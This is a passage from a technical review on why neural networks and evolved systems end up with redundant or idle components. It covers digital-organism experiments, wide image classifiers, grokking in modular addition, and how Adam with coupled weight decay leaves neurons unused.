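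A simple calculation shows why the winner changes. If a program replicates at rate w, each copy receives U mutations on average, and a fraction p of mutations is fatal, then the program's lineage grows in proportion to w·e^(−pU). For two programs, the advantage switches at

U = ln(w₁/w₂) / (p₁ − p₂).

If one program replicates 1.5 times as fast as another, but 80% of its mutations are fatal compared with 40% of the slower program's, the slower program outcompetes it once U, the average number of mutations per replication, exceeds about 1.

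Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions between the 12 pairs and confirmed the main result. The original switching points averaged 1.4 mutations per copy and ranged from about 0.9 to 3.7. When they randomised the starting conditions of each competition, the average rose to 2.0, and one pair showed no clear pattern.

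*The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (2008) reports a broader test with 180 lineages, three mutation rates and three population sizes. High mutation rates again favoured robustness, while population size had no direct effect.

Genomes can be robust without containing duplicates. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* (2024) finds that digital organisms become more robust when their genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits. Mutation can even favor genomes with less spare material, because a longer genome offers more targets. In the simulations of *Genome Streamlining* (2024), raising the mutation rate could make genomes shrink.

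Robustness can also increase when all the surviving genotypes are equally fit. Suppose there are five such genotypes. One, the hub, can mutate harmlessly into any of the other four, which can mutate harmlessly only into the hub. All other mutations are fatal. A single lineage that keeps its genotype whenever a mutation would be fatal spends a fifth of its time at each genotype, so it has an average of 1.6 harmless mutations available. In a large population, members with the hub genotype lose fewer offspring to fatal mutations, so they make up a third of the population and the average is 2. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999) shows that this population average depends only on how harmless mutations connect the genotypes, provided that population size times mutation rate is much greater than one.

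### Which of these conditions gradient training shares

Gradient training without weight decay resembles the performance-only runs of Clune and colleagues, and weight decay is the nearest equivalent of their connection cost. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues make this comparison in *How evolution learns to generalise*, where they treat a cost on interactions between genes as a form of regularisation. The cost can favour small connections (an L2 penalty, on squared weights) or few connections (an L1 penalty, on absolute weights).

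Copying a neuron with all its connections doubles its penalty if the penalty counts connections. In a two-layer ReLU network, replacing a neuron with two balanced copies that share its original strength raises its L1 penalty by 41% but leaves its L2 penalty unchanged. Ordinary weight decay, which is an L2 penalty, should therefore remove idle neurons more reliably than duplicate ones.

Gradient descent can also respond to a tiny penalty more reliably than selection among cranes did, because weight decay shrinks an unused weight at every step, even when there is no lighter competitor to select.

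Dropout resembles failure during development more than it resembles mutation, because a dropped neuron is intact again at the next step. In the *E. coli* experiment, a spare copy could rescue a cell's fluorescence once, but the cell's descendants then had only one working copy. Under dropout, the same spare can help repeatedly. Dropout therefore corresponds to a large e and a u close to zero in the condition for keeping a duplicate gene.

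Selection favours robustness only when damage is frequent enough to outweigh robustness's drawbacks. The robust digital organisms replicated much more slowly than their rivals, so they won only when mutations were very frequent. A duplicate neuron need not reduce fitness, so selection could favour it even if damage were much rarer, although only weakly.

The hub genotype has an advantage only in a population, and neither ordinary training nor the mutate-and-accept scheme of Whitelam and colleagues uses a population. A single network may still drift into broad regions of equally good weights, simply because those regions are larger.

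Evolution strategies come closer to having a population. They add random noise to all of a network's weights to make a set of offspring, score each one, and move the parent's weights towards the noise patterns that scored well, but the offspring never reproduce. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of language models this way with only 30 offspring at a time. One 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 10% to 60.5%.

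Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that the evolution strategy maximises the average score of the perturbed networks, which favours weights that tolerate perturbation. They added random noise to the weights of networks that controlled a simulated walking humanoid about equally well. Networks from the evolution strategy kept more of their performance than those from a genetic algorithm or from TRPO, a gradient-based method of training on rewards.

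The genetic algorithm used literal selection within a population of 12,501, but its mutations were about nine times smaller than the evolution strategy's. Its networks were the least robust of the three, even against mutations of the size used in their training. Competition between variants was therefore not enough to produce robustness. The experiment also did not measure whether networks had backup components, which is different from tolerating small changes to every weight.

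A network does not necessarily become more tolerant of perturbation as this kind of training continues. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems. Before training, random perturbations hardly changed its average score. After 100 steps they consistently lowered it, and after 500 steps they lowered it more. For much of the training every offspring scored worse than the parent, but the parent kept improving because the offspring's relative scores still indicated which directions were better. The growing sensitivity may partly reflect that a trained model's score is higher and so can fall further. It does not contradict the humanoid result, because Lehman and colleagues compared different methods at similar scores, while Dailey and colleagues followed one method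 as scores rose.

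## Experiments that make networks wider than the task needs

If redundancy comes from spare capacity, it should grow as a network becomes wider. Researchers can test this by adding neurons while keeping the task and training method fixed, then examining what the added neurons do. An added neuron could stay idle, duplicate others, take on part of a distributed computation or learn something new. In small image classifiers, many added neurons are removable or duplicates, and the duplicates can make the network more accurate.

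### What the added neurons become

Casper and colleagues, whose construction separated idle units from duplicates, also trained real networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard one. They trained AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In Inception-v3, they widened only one layer beyond the standard width. The wider networks were at least as accurate on test images as the narrower ones.

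The researchers deleted units at random and used the share of the network's labels that stayed the same to estimate how many units were removable. They estimated how many were repeated from the correlations between units' activities. In every deep network, at least one of the two measures rose with width. Wider versions of ResNet18 had more removable units and more repeated ones, while wider versions of Inception-v3 tolerated deletions better but had fewer correlated units.

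The 2021 version of *Frivolous Units*, by Casper, Boix and colleagues, turned these measures into counts. The removable count is the number of randomly chosen units that the network can lose before more than 20% of its labels change. The repeated count comes from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a layer's activity varies. If 60 directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 units, the repeated count is 40. In the ImageNet networks, each doubling of width multiplied the removable count by 3.15 to 3.86 and the repeated count by 1.79 to 2.20.

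If doubling a layer's width more than doubles the number of removable units, those units make up a larger share of the layer, but most of the extra width may still be useful. For example, if 10 of a layer's 100 units are removable and doubling the width triples that number, the wider layer has 30 removable units. The number of non-removable units has still risen by 80, from 90 to 170. Casper and colleagues found that the numbers of non-removable and non-repeated units also increased with width, though they less than doubled when the width doubled.

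The size of the random starting weights helped determine which kind of redundancy appeared. When AlexNet started from smaller weights (Glorot initialisation), wider networks had more removable units but hardly more correlated ones. Larger starting weights (He initialisation) had the opposite effect, and a third scheme gave results in between. All these networks learned the same task, and the loss is the same whether a neuron is idle or a well-balanced copy of another, so the starting weights plausibly determine which of the two appears.

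Redundancy also grew with width in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, so it does not show that a network has found a general rule. One exception was a network with a single hidden layer, large starting weights and inputs made of 10,000 unrelated numbers. By the 2019 measures, neither kind of redundancy grew with width in this network. By the 2021 count, the number of removable units grew at the usual rate but started much lower.

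Distributed computation also tolerates random deletions, as in the ten-neuron example, so the removable count probably includes many neurons that contribute to the output.

### Wide layers that contain several copies of themselves

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked more closely at what such neurons have in common. They kept a random chunk of w neurons in the last hidden layer of a wide image classifier and set the others to zero. They then measured the error on test images without retraining, and repeated this for 500 random chunks of each size.

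For small chunks, the error fell steeply as w increased. Above a critical size, it fell more slowly, approximately as

error(w) − error(∞) ∝ 1/√w,

where error(∞) is the error of an average over 20 of the widest networks. Complete networks whose last hidden layer had only w neurons followed much the same curve. A large enough random piece of a wide layer therefore did about as well as a narrower network trained from scratch.

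The inverse square root is the rate at which averaging reduces independent errors, so four times as many measurements halve the uncertainty. Doimo and colleagues concluded that a wide layer contains several "clones", versions of the same information that each have their own small random errors. Two further tests supported this conclusion by showing that linear combinations of the neurons in one clone reproduced the whole layer's activity almost perfectly, and that the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated.

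| Task | Neurons in last hidden layer | Neurons in the smallest clone | Approximate number of clones | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digit (MNIST) | 512 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1,024 | 200 | 5 | 14 |

A clone is a group of neurons that can differ from one another. But one clone can reproduce the rest of the layer, so most of the layer's neurons are close to linear combinations of others and are duplicates in that sense.

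The last column of the table gives the number of coordinates needed to describe how the layer's activity varies across the images. Doimo (2025) argues in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* that the task almost completely determines this number. If widening the layer does not increase the number, the added neurons must encode information the layer already holds.

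These copies are useful because averaging over them makes the network more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a network with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer, already enough for one clone, classified 95.2% of test images correctly. A network four times as wide reached 96.1%. On CIFAR-100, going from 256 to 1,024 neurons raised accuracy from 79.6% to 81.9%. Test images play no part in training, so the gain in test accuracy cannot have produced the clones and is instead a side effect of whatever did.

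### The conditions under which clones form

Doimo and colleagues found clones only when they trained with weight decay and continued until the network classified every training image correctly.

The same two architectures, at the same width and on the same images, did not split into clones when trained without weight decay. The error of random chunks no longer followed the inverse square root, and the remaining differences between chunks stayed correlated throughout training. This fits poorly with the idea that redundancy is a neutral leftover, since a mild penalty on weights should then reduce it. The splitting calculation suggests a possible reason. Weight decay spreads output weight evenly across duplicates, which would allow any random chunk to stand in for the whole layer. The researchers did not test this explanation.

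Clones also appeared late in training. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, chunks of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the full network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 19.4% to 17.6% over the corresponding period. The clones may not explain all of this improvement, because the learning rate was also falling towards zero, which often lowers test error by itself.

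Doimo and colleagues found no clones in a network that could not fit its training data. On ImageNet, they widened a ResNet50 until its last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the standard number, but it still misclassified about 8% of the training images. A chunk of 4,096 neurons reproduced the whole layer's activity less well than much smaller chunks had on the easier tasks.

The width of the earlier layers matters too. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network left its test error roughly unchanged. When the researchers fixed the last layer at 128 neurons and widened the layers before it, clones of only about 16 neurons appeared.

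Casper and colleagues found that weight decay, dropout and artificially varied training images had only modest effects on how redundancy grew. This need not conflict with the requirement for weight decay, because the two groups measured different things. Casper and colleagues counted how many directions a layer's activity occupies, and that activity can occupy few directions without the layer splitting into chunks that each work alone.

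Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, provide evidence that networks trained without weight decay have spare capacity of a less convenient kind. They trained "student" networks of various widths to imitate a small "teacher" network, so they knew how much width the task needed. They then looked for directions in weight space and counted how many they had to keep to preserve the student's performance. Moving along one of these directions changes many weights at once in fixed proportions.

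Each added neuron, which brought 21 parameters, raised this count by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 once the student was wider. More than 90% of the parameter directions added beyond the teacher's width were therefore spare, at least for moderate tolerances. But three standard pruning methods, applied without retraining, had to keep more weights as the students grew. The redundancy lay in combinations of weights, so deleting individual weights or neurons could not remove it.

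Recalculating the output weights after pruning closed much of this gap, as would be expected if many of the deleted neurons had partial duplicates that could replace them only with larger output weights. The same researchers also trained networks of different widths to recognise MNIST digits. The number of necessary directions rose roughly in proportion to width, although accuracy barely changed, so not all the extra parameters were redundant, even on this easy task.

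### Spare for one task but not for another

ImageNet networks can have redundancy in their last hidden layer even though no clones were found on ImageNet. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, used networks trained on ImageNet for other image tasks. They kept a random subset of neurons from the last hidden layer and trained a linear probe on them, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the neurons' activities. On CIFAR-10, a probe using a random 20% of a ResNet50's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using all of them.

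This is an easier test than the one Doimo and colleagues applied, because the probe learns new output weights for the remaining neurons and separates ten classes instead of 1,000. The same layer was much less redundant on other tasks.

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (a transformer for images) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
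| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

*Share of randomly chosen neurons that each network could lose while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.*

Nanda and colleagues found that nine in ten of ResNet50's neurons were dispensable on CIFAR-10, but only two in ten were dispensable for distinguishing 102 kinds of flower. As they removed neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes, so neurons that seemed dispensable based on average accuracy still mattered for some images.

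Random subsets work because the information is spread throughout the layer. Once k exceeded about 20% of the neurons, a probe on k random neurons did nearly as well as one on the k directions in which the layer's activity varied most. The redundancy gradually disappeared when the researchers trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last hidden layers, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed more than 90% of them.

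Varying the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference to diffused redundancy, even though dropout should encourage networks to spread information across neurons. A penalty on correlated activity also made almost no difference. Nanda and colleagues suggest that diffused redundancy may be unavoidable in a wide enough layer. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images slightly altered to mislead it, did increase redundancy. Redundancy may therefore depend more on disturbances to a network's inputs than on direct damage to its neurons, although these experiments compare only a few training methods.

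### Equivalent states that never merge

A network can also draw more distinctions than its task requires. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studied this in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden neurons' activity at each step. The task, streaming parity, was to read a string of zeros and ones and output 1 if the number of ones was odd and 0 if it was even. This requires only two internal states, odd and even, with a switch between them whenever a 1 arrives.

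Van Rossem and Saxe gave the network 100 hidden neurons and trained it without weight decay on every sequence of up to ten symbols. They recorded the hidden activity after each sequence and treated nearly identical activity patterns as a single state. This let them describe the network as a finite automaton, a list of states with rules for moving between them.

The network first learned a separate state for each training sequence, in effect memorising the answers. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton was finite and the network correctly answered sequences as long as 10,000 symbols. The final automaton still had far more than two states. A standard algorithm for merging equivalent states reduced it to the two-state solution, so the extra states had no effect on the answers.

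States merge because the output changes smoothly with the hidden activity. Suppose that two nearby states require the same output, and only one of them gives it. Moving the other state closer to the first corrects its output, so gradient descent draws the two together. From a simplified model of this attraction, van Rossem and Saxe derived two requirements for a merger. The states must need the same outputs after every possible continuation, and

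N · G^(n−m) > C.

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences that led to the states. G is the factor by which each step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between states, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture.

Since G is less than 1 when the starting weights are small, the left side increases with m if N stays the same. Long sequences pass through more shrinking steps, so their states start closer together and can merge. States reached after only a few symbols start too far apart to merge. In the experiment, states merged only above a certain sequence length, and all 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every future output. Some equivalent pairs above that length stayed separate, possibly because they never came close enough during training for the attraction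 to act.

These surplus states fit the neutral-leftover explanation well. Once the automaton is finite and correct, merging the remaining equivalent states would not lower the loss, and this network had no weight decay or other penalty that might have favoured a simpler solution. But the redundancy is in the network's states, and a network could have redundant states without duplicate neurons. The experiment varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights, but not the width.

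### Why language models may differ

Clones formed only in networks that fitted their training data perfectly, which a language model generally cannot do because the same words can have different continuations in different texts. A language model also has to distinguish far more than ten or a hundred classes. If even a layer of 8,192 neurons was too narrow to copy everything needed for ImageNet, extra neurons in a language model may be more useful for something other than copying.

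Extra neurons can help keep features apart. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, several features share a neuron and interfere with one another. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, increased the number of neurons while keeping the total number of non-zero weights constant. Accuracy rose in several kinds of network, including convolutional image classifiers, and rose most where interference had been greatest. Splitting each neuron's weights at random worked nearly as well as splitting them with knowledge of the features. The added neurons helped by reducing overlap between features rather than by averaging over copies.

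Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measured how width affects the number of directions in which activity varies in the MLP blocks of LLaMA, GPT-2 and nGPT models. A count that gives some weight to weak directions grew steadily with width. A stricter count, based on the participation ratio, grew more slowly than width and less predictably. Widening these blocks therefore mainly added directions with little activity. Some of these directions may be unused capacity, but a direction that matters only for rare words would also show little activity on average.

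The vision experiments also concentrate on the last hidden layer. Deletions there cannot reveal backup components because no later hidden layer can compensate for them. Transformers also have attention heads, which may behave differently from neurons. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction with remainders, its attention patterns became more varied and then merged, much like the states of the recurrent network, but its hidden activity showed no clear merging.

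## Experiments that change the optimiser or the weight decay

Two networks of the same width can solve a task by the same method but use very different numbers of neurons. Experiments on modular addition show that the optimiser and the form of weight decay largely determine how many neurons a network uses. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p, so with p = 31 the sum of 20 and 15 is 4. Researchers know in detail how small networks solve this task, so they can tell whether a change in training altered the method or only the number of neurons.

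### Grokking and the memorising circuit

Small networks learning modular addition often first fit the training examples perfectly while getting almost every other example wrong. Their test accuracy rises only much later, often to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of all pairs of numbers for p = 113, using AdamW. The trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding numbers becomes adding angles, and a sum that passes p comes back round to the start. For inputs a and b, each possible answer c gets the score

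cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where k is a frequency, the number of times the circle wraps round as a number goes from 0 to p. The score is highest when c is the correct remainder. A single frequency separates the answers poorly: with p = 31 and k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.98 out of 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for several frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer. This network used five.

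The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the circular method, but its test loss stayed high. In the final "cleanup" phase, until about epoch 14,000, the memorised solution faded, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply and the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly. Before the cleanup, the network contained two circuits that could each answer the training pairs, so each was partly redundant on those inputs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of the memorising circuit to weight decay, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

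In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why a general circuit replaces the memorising one. Even when every training answer is correct, larger logits lower the loss further, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Together, these pressures favour the more *efficient* circuit, which produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional training example, but a general circuit does not, so the general circuit should be more efficient only above a critical amount of training data.

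To test this, the researchers took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on a subset of the same pairs. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". As the theory predicts, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because a stronger penalty does not change which circuit can fit the training data with a smaller weight norm. Weight decay therefore removes whichever circuit needs the larger norm to fit the current training data, even if it is the one that generalises.

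Efficiency under weight decay cannot fully explain grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, in networks whose total weight kept growing. Varma and colleagues acknowledge such cases and suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking usually takes longer with less decay.

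Sager and colleagues, whose addition networks appeared in the first section, measured the surplus weight more directly. They calculated how much of a network's weight lies in directions that, to a first approximation, do not affect its outputs for the training pairs. This quantity started at about 30 and ended between 5 and 8.5 under the training methods that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 under those that only memorised. When they varied the weight decay within one method, all the runs with moderate decay generalised, and none without decay did so in 15,000 epochs. However, no single early value of the measure predicted which runs would generalise.

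The efficiency theory predicts which circuit training will favour but not how many neurons that circuit will use. Splitting a ReLU neuron of a two-layer network into balanced copies leaves the weight-decay penalty unchanged, so the penalty alone does not determine the number. Using many neurons can also help. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron specialised in one of 11 frequencies, an average of about 47 neurons per frequency. Neurons with the same frequency shared a computation rather than simply duplicating one another. Each gave a noisy signal, but their phases (starting points on the circle) were evenly spread, so their errors cancelled when the network added their outputs.

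### The same method with more neurons

Sager and colleagues changed the number of neurons in use while keeping the task and starting weights the same. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each. They trained it on 60% of the 961 pairs for p = 31, using Adam with coupled weight decay, and studied the first hidden layer.

They measured each neuron's contribution by the length of its vector of outgoing weights, calculated the participation ratio from these lengths, and multiplied it by the number of neurons to get the effective number of neurons. For example, if four neurons have outgoing lengths of 4, 4, 2 and 0, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 36. The participation ratio is 10²/(4 × 36) ≈ 0.69, and the effective number is 4 × 0.69 ≈ 2.8, so the layer is as concentrated as if 2.8 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing.

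The standard network fitted its training pairs by epoch 100, when participation was at least 0.997. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, participation had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67. It changed by at most 0.05 during the rest of the run, and runs ten times as long also ended at about 0.6. The idle neurons therefore appeared during the grokking delay, while the network was building its general method.

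To distribute the work more evenly, the researchers used *credit equalisation*. A neuron's credit is the length of the gradient g of its incoming weights, written ‖g‖. If ḡ is the average credit in the layer, the method replaces g by

(g/‖g‖) × ((1 − β)‖g‖ + βḡ).

This changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. At β = 0 nothing changes. At β = 1 every neuron with a non-zero gradient gets the same credit, so two neurons with credits of 3 and 1, for example, both get 2.

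At full strength, this change raised the effective number of neurons from about 154 to 254. Even at β = 0.25, no neuron was nearly unused, which the researchers define as having an outgoing weight vector less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. The total size of the weights and the training loss both stayed within a few percent of their usual values. Both kinds of network used the circular method, as shown by fitting a formula of that form to their logits for the training pairs. The fitted formula classified every unseen pair correctly for both kinds.

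A neuron's outgoing weights are an imperfect measure of its importance, because a ReLU neuron with small outgoing weights can have the same effect as one with large outgoing weights if its incoming weights are larger. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed each neuron in turn and measured how the correct answer's logit changed. Participation by this measure rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so the redistribution was real, but less complete than it appeared from the weights alone.

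The difference between ordinary and equalised training grew with width. As the researchers widened the layer from 32 to 2,048 neurons, the effective number of neurons under ordinary training rose from 30 to 332, but its share of the layer fell from 94% to 16%. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. With equalisation, the effective number in the widest layer was 2,046, so spare width does not have to leave neurons idle.

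Equalisation also worked on networks that had already grokked. Participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. When the researchers switched equalised networks back to ordinary training, participation fell from 0.99 to 0.72 over 30,000 epochs and was still falling when the run ended. Ordinary training therefore creates idle neurons, even in a network that starts with none.

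### Why some neurons drop out

The explanation depends on how weight decay enters the optimiser. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), Loshchilov and Hutter showed that coupled and decoupled decay are not equivalent in optimisers such as Adam. With coupled decay, Adam's input is g + λw, where g is the gradient of the loss for a weight w and λ is the strength of the decay. With decoupled decay, as in AdamW, the input is only g. Both optimisers divide their input by a running estimate of its typical size, so small and large inputs lead to steps of similar size.

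Suppose two weights both equal 1 and λ is 0.001, so each has a decay term of 0.001. If the first weight's gradient is 0.01, the decay term is a tenth of the gradient and has little effect. If the second weight's gradient is 0.0001, the decay term is ten times the gradient. Adam scales up the small sum of the two to a step of normal size, and most of that step shrinks the weight. AdamW scales the gradients alone and applies the decay separately, so both weights lose the same small fraction to decay.

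Coupled decay can shrink weights much faster than AdamW does. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 1 that gets no gradient from the loss initially shrinks by about 0.001 per step under coupled decay. AdamW with the same settings removes only a millionth of the weight per step, so it needs much stronger decay to have a comparable effect. Of the four strengths Sager and colleagues tried with AdamW, from 0.001 to 1, only the strongest produced grokking within 20,000 epochs.

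Earlier work had identified parts of this mechanism. Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018), analysed ReLU neurons that are rarely active, so decay dominates their updates. The number of steps needed to shrink such a neuron's weight to a small size δ grows with log(1/δ) for gradient descent with momentum, but only with log log(1/δ) for Adam. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), found that under coupled decay, but not under AdamW, the size at which a neuron's weights settle depends on the size of its gradient.

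Sager and colleagues combine these results into one condition: a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that does not come from the gradient. In the standard network, that part is the coupled decay. To test the condition, they rescaled the gradient and the decay separately, using the factor by which equalisation would change each neuron's gradient.

| What the researchers rescaled for each neuron | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons |
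|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 84 |
| The gradient (credit equalisation) | 0.99 | 0 |
| Only the decay, by the inverse factor | 0.99 | 0 |
| The gradient and the decay, by the same factor | 0.57 | 92 |

Changing only the weight decay worked as well as equalising the gradients, and equalising the gradients had no such effect when the decay changed in proportion to them. The ratio of gradient to decay, not the size of the gradient alone, therefore determines which neurons stay in use.

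Small differences between neurons can persist because a neuron's incoming gradient depends on its outgoing weights. If those weights shrink, the gradient weakens too and counteracts weight decay less. In a simplified linear model, two units must jointly produce an output of 1, and they start with contributions of 0.01 and 0.04. Under ordinary gradient descent, each contribution grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio stays at one to four and the units end at 0.2 and 0.8. With equalised gradients, the square roots of the contributions grow by equal amounts, and the units end at about 0.43 and 0.57.

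In the real network, too, neurons became idle only when the same ones kept getting weak gradients. When the researchers kept the credits unequal but reassigned them at random at every step, participation reached 0.99. Holding every neuron's incoming weights at a fixed length had much less effect (participation of 0.66), as did changing the learning rate and decay strength (0.53 to 0.63). Dropout spread the work across neurons, as the variance calculation predicts, with participation of 0.95 when it disabled a tenth of the neurons and 0.99 when it disabled half.

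The condition also covers networks in which each neuron has a trainable gain, a number that multiplies its activity. Layer normalisation, which rescales activity across a layer, usually includes such gains. With layer normalisation, the addition network's participation fell to 0.37 because decay acted on the gains as well as on the outgoing weights. Participation rose to nearly 1 when the researchers adjusted both decay terms to each neuron's credit.

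### Groups of neurons and other optimisers

Equalisation has its full effect only when it treats neurons individually. Sager and colleagues divided the layer into groups and rescaled all the gradients in each group by the same factor, so that groups had equal average credit but neurons within a group could still differ. With groups of eight or more, participation stayed within about 0.02 of its usual value of 0.60. It rose to 0.70 with groups of four and 0.75 with pairs, in which the neuron with the stronger gradient still keeps its advantage. When each neuron had its own factor, participation reached 0.99.

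This helps explain why replacing Adam with another optimiser usually made little difference. Seven alternatives with coupled decay, including RMSProp, Muon and Shampoo, produced participation between 0.47 and 0.61. An eighth, Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately, reached 0.99, but it ran without weight decay, so the increase may be due to the normalisation, the lack of decay, or both. Adam-mini also normalises each neuron's update separately, but it includes the coupled decay in what it normalises, and its participation was only 0.59. Giving neurons updates of similar size is therefore not enough to produce high participation if most of a weak neuron's update is still decay.

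With AdamW, whose weight decay was much stronger but decoupled, the addition network reached a participation ratio of 0.91 without equalisation. Equalisation raised the ratio to 0.96, and the per-neuron condition does not explain this small increase.

Image classifiers show a similar difference between the two forms of decay, although decoupled decay can still leave idle units. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Mehta, Kim and Theobalt counted the features that could be removed from a trained network. With Adam and coupled decay, about 70% of features were removable on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. With decoupled decay and comparable performance, the figures were 40% and 3%. Without regularisation, there was no such sparsity. The large difference between the two datasets under decoupled decay suggests that the task also matters. CIFAR-100 has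 ten times as many classes, so more features may get a strong enough gradient to keep them active.

### What idle neurons cost and what they are good for

Sager and colleagues compared the ordinary addition networks with fully equalised ones. They deleted neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining and, in a separate test, trained the intact networks on new operations.

| Test | Ordinary training | Equalised training | New network |
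|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while deleting 0–80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% | – |
| Most damaging deletions needed to push accuracy below 50% | 23 | 61 | – |
| Neurons prunable in order of size, keeping 90% accuracy | 62% | 20% | – |
| Neurons prunable by careful choice, keeping 90% accuracy | 191 | 160 | – |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

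Robustness to random deletion depended on how evenly the outgoing weights were distributed, not on what made them even. When the researchers forced the outgoing weights to be nearly equal without changing the gradients, the network tolerated random deletions as well as an equalised one.

The two pruning results differ because a neuron's size is a poor guide to its importance when all neurons have similar outgoing weights. Removing the smallest neurons first soon damaged the equalised network. When the researchers instead removed whichever neuron raised the training loss least at each step, they could remove 160 of its 256 neurons, not far short of the 191 they could remove from the ordinary network. A network can therefore spread its work evenly without needing every neuron. The AdamW network, for example, had a participation ratio of 0.93 in this experiment but needed only 77 neurons for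 95% accuracy, compared with 70 for the network trained with Adam and coupled decay.

The smallest circuit that pruning finds also depends on training. In layers of 2,048 neurons, careful pruning to 95% accuracy kept an average of 171 neurons after equalised training, 73 after ordinary training, and 18 when each neuron was given a decayed gain. All three networks used the same general method, so the size of a pruned circuit does not reliably measure how many neurons the task requires.

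Idle neurons helped networks switch from addition to subtraction, which can use the same frequencies but has to combine them differently. Ordinary networks learned subtraction in an average of 652 epochs, less than half the 1,480 that equalised networks took. When the researchers first removed the nearly unused neurons, which left accuracy on addition unchanged, the ordinary networks' average rose to 1,204 epochs, so the idle neurons accounted for about two thirds of the advantage.

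The advantage did not extend to every new task. Both kinds of network learned multiplication more slowly if they had learned addition first. Neither kind had a consistent advantage on tasks that only required a change in how the network read out its existing sum, such as adding 7 to the answer.

The benefit for subtraction cannot explain why the idle neurons exist, because training on addition never tested the network on a later task. That benefit is a side effect of how weight decay works. By contrast, the extra connections in the networks evolved by Clune and colleagues did not help those networks adapt. Many of those connections were probably in use, whereas training on a new task can change an idle neuron without disturbing what the network already does.

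### Idle neurons in a small language model

Sager and colleagues tested whether the per-neuron condition holds outside arithmetic by training a transformer with 30 million parameters on 393 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. With Adam and coupled decay, 24% of its MLP neurons were nearly unused by the end of training. Most of these were in the first two of its six blocks, where about half the neurons were nearly unused. Adjusting the decay to each neuron's gradient reduced the overall share to 1.3% and lowered the loss on unseen text from 1.378 to 1.367.

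This language model predicted text slightly better when the neurons that would have gone idle stayed in use, but equalisation had slightly lowered test accuracy in the addition networks. A language model has much more to learn than a network that adds two small numbers, so a neuron that decay removes is more likely to be one the model could have used.

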